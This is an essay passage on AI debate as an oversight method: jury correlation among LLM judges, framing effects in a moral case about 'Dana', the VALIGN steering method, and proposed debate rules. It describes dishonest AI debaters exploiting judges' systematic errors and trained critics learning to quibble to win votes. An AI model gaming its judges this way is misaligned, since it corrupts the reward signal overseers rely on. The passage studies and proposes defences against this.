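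In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, juries made up of a single Qwen3 model had correlations between judges of 0.944 to 0.972. At the lower figure, seven judges count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.944), or about 1.05 independent ones. For MiniMax juries the correlations were around 0.7, so seven judges count as about 1.4. Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors, perhaps partly because different companies train their models on much of the same writing.

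Adding judges may not protect against a misleading shift, even if their errors are independent, because it helps only when judges are more likely to resist the shift than to be misled by it. If "Dana betrayed her employer's trust" misleads each judge 60 percent of the time, a majority of three independent judges would be wrong 65 percent of the time, and a majority of seven would be wrong 71 percent of the time.

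A debater can also look for whatever the jury gets wrong. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris et al. also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias, and stress that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, not just typical ones. Carro and colleagues didn't test this, because they assigned each debater a fixed statement to defend.

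The argument for diversity is plausible in Dana's case. A judge who cares most about loyalty may accept the word "betrayed" without question, while one who cares most about safety may ask what was in the memo. But a diverse jury can also split because its members have different values, and then the verdict may depend on who chose the jury. Developers may learn more from when the split appears. If the judges mostly agree after reading a plain account and divide only after one side speaks of betrayal, the developers know which word to examine and could treat the verdict as uncertain instead of using it as a reward.

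*Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists moral blind spots, limited attention and cognitive biases among the human errors that can distort training. It also raises the question of how to design evaluations that reduce their effect. AISI suggests assuming that people answer some unknown small share of questions wrongly. The debate would then include a check for whether errors in that share could reverse the result. If they could, the result would be reported as uncertain. If the verdict on Dana depended entirely on whether her act was a betrayal, such a check should flag it. But many moral disputes depend on one or two judgments, so the check might flag most of them.

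### Steadying the judge from inside

Hwang and colleagues tried to make language models less sensitive to framing with a method called VALIGN, which changes how a model processes a case. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before choosing its next word. VALIGN alters one of these lists about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

First, the researchers ask the model what criteria or values it uses to make decisions, and record the numbers at that layer. This gives them a direction *w*, which is supposed to represent the model's own values. Next, they compare the numbers for plain scenarios with those for versions that differ in vividness or time horizon, and find the four directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, in which this wording moves the numbers most. Finally, when the model reads a new case, they tell it to step back from the urgency,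 vividness and emotional pull of the presentation and let its core values guide it. They also push its list of numbers, *h*, towards *w*:

*s* = *h* + *αw*,

where *α* sets the strength of the push. Then they remove whatever part of the result lies in the four unwanted directions:

*h*′ = *s* − Σ (*s* · *v*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ.

The table shows how often the models changed their decisions across all kinds of framing in FRAGILE, including when they got only a similar instruction about values.

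| Model | No protection | Instruction alone | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN helped all three models, though unevenly. For Qwen, the instruction alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and it is far easier to use. The instruction worked best as a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It helped Qwen less when placed before or after the case, and didn't help Llama or Mistral at all there.

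Other instructions seemed to do harm. When the models were told to evaluate the case objectively, flip rates rose to between 50 and 54 percent. Asking them to reason before deciding had a similar effect. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such prompts amplify the effect of framing. But these rates are close to what random choices would give, so the prompts may just have disrupted the models' answers.

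Value-laden wording is the framing most like "betrayed". VALIGN cut the flip rate for it from 39.9 to 12.8 percent in Llama, 47.2 to 32.5 in Qwen, and 36.3 to 31.5 in Mistral. The step involving the four unwanted directions contributed little to this improvement, since Llama did slightly better on value-laden wording without it, but the step mattered for urgent and vivid wording. So the improvement on value-laden wording comes from the instruction and the push towards the model's values. No part of VALIGN deals with how general a description is.

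Researchers could look for a direction that represents generality by comparing pairs such as "Dana gave a journalist a confidential memo" and "Dana disclosed confidential information". Removing that direction would be risky because a judge has to distinguish a case from a principle to see that the clerk who leaked patients' records is a counterexample to the defender's broad principle but not to his narrow one.

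### Could a steadier judge miss what matters?

A judge that never changed its mind would have a perfect flip rate, so Hwang and colleagues also checked whether VALIGN made decisions more accurate. On framed medical cases, accuracy was 0.2 to 8.2 points higher with VALIGN than without it. This is somewhat reassuring, because a method that suppresses urgent wording might have made the models ignore real medical urgency.

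The results were worse for conflicts between a person's roles, the cases most like Dana's. With value-laden wording, Mistral's accuracy fell by 18.8 points to 42.1 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. Llama lost 4.9 to 14.3 points, depending on the framing, while Qwen gained 1.2 to 16.5. Hwang and colleagues suggest that these cases require a model to weigh obligations, while VALIGN pushes it towards its own values, which may not fit the case.

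If that is right, VALIGN could replace one bias with another. A model that gives loyalty great weight might condemn Dana however anyone described her, and would look admirably consistent. The falls in accuracy are a good reason to test whether the models had stopped responding to moral details, though they don't prove it. Researchers could reword Dana's case without changing the facts, and separately change a fact, such as by making the brake tests genuine. A good judge would keep its verdict when only the wording changed and reconsider it when the fact changed, while a judge that changed less in both tests would just be more stubborn.

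VALIGN also needs access to a model's internal numbers, so it can't help human judges or people who use a model only through a company's service. Hwang and colleagues tested it on single decisions, not on a judge who hears two debaters.

### Proposed rules for debate

The analysis of Dana's case suggests three rules that might make shifts less effective, but the experiments described here didn't test them.

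The debaters could first agree on the question and the meaning of its main terms. For example, they might debate whether Dana was right to break her secrecy agreement to expose falsified brake tests, and define "betrayal" as exploiting someone's trust for gain. If they instead defined it as any broken promise, the critic could call Dana's act a betrayal but couldn't later treat the word as meaning something worse. Whoever words the question may decide the case, as Justice White nearly did in *Bowers*, so the debaters could settle the wording before a coin toss assigns their sides. They should still be free to change the level of description later if they announce the change and give a reason, because a stricter rule would forbid honest counterexamples.

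A second rule would require debaters to test each principle against a matched case. If the critic says that employees must never betray an employer's trust, the defender could ask about the campaign group's employee who exposed a hidden danger. This is the swap test, but it works less well on an AI debater than on a person. A human critic may hesitate to condemn someone he admires, whereas a model rewarded only for winning this debate loses nothing by condemning everyone. It would be better for the judge to decide the matched case too, in a separate session. If the two verdicts differ, the judge should have to name a relevant difference between the cases before the verdict counts. This doubles the work of judging, and the debaters will sometimes disagree about whether the cases match.

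Finally, the rules could let a debater demand a restatement. The defender would say, "Describe what Dana did without the word 'betrayed'," and the critic would have to answer from its own word allowance. The demand takes eight words, instead of the 73 that the defender needed to explain the problem. If the critic can say only that Dana broke a secrecy agreement, the judge learns how little "betrayed" added. If the critic replies that she also ignored a regulator who could have acted, it has made a better argument than before. Cross-examination is similar, but it involves asking an earlier copy of the debater what it meant, while this rule makes the debater rephrase its claim.

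The critic might answer with another loaded word, such as "disloyal", so the defender would need more than one demand. But the number would have to be small, because a trained debater might challenge harmless words to use up its opponent's word allowance. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' study learned to quibble because quibbles occasionally won votes. To discourage this, the challenger could lose a few words from its own allowance whenever the judge finds that the restatement changed nothing.

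Some of these rules are easier to enforce than others. Kenton and colleagues could penalize long critiques during training because a program can count words, but no program can yet reliably tell when a debater has changed the level of description unfairly. The first rule therefore depends on the judge noticing violations, which a skilled debater would try to prevent. Demanding a restatement requires only that the opponent notice the loaded word, and the opponent is rewarded for noticing it.
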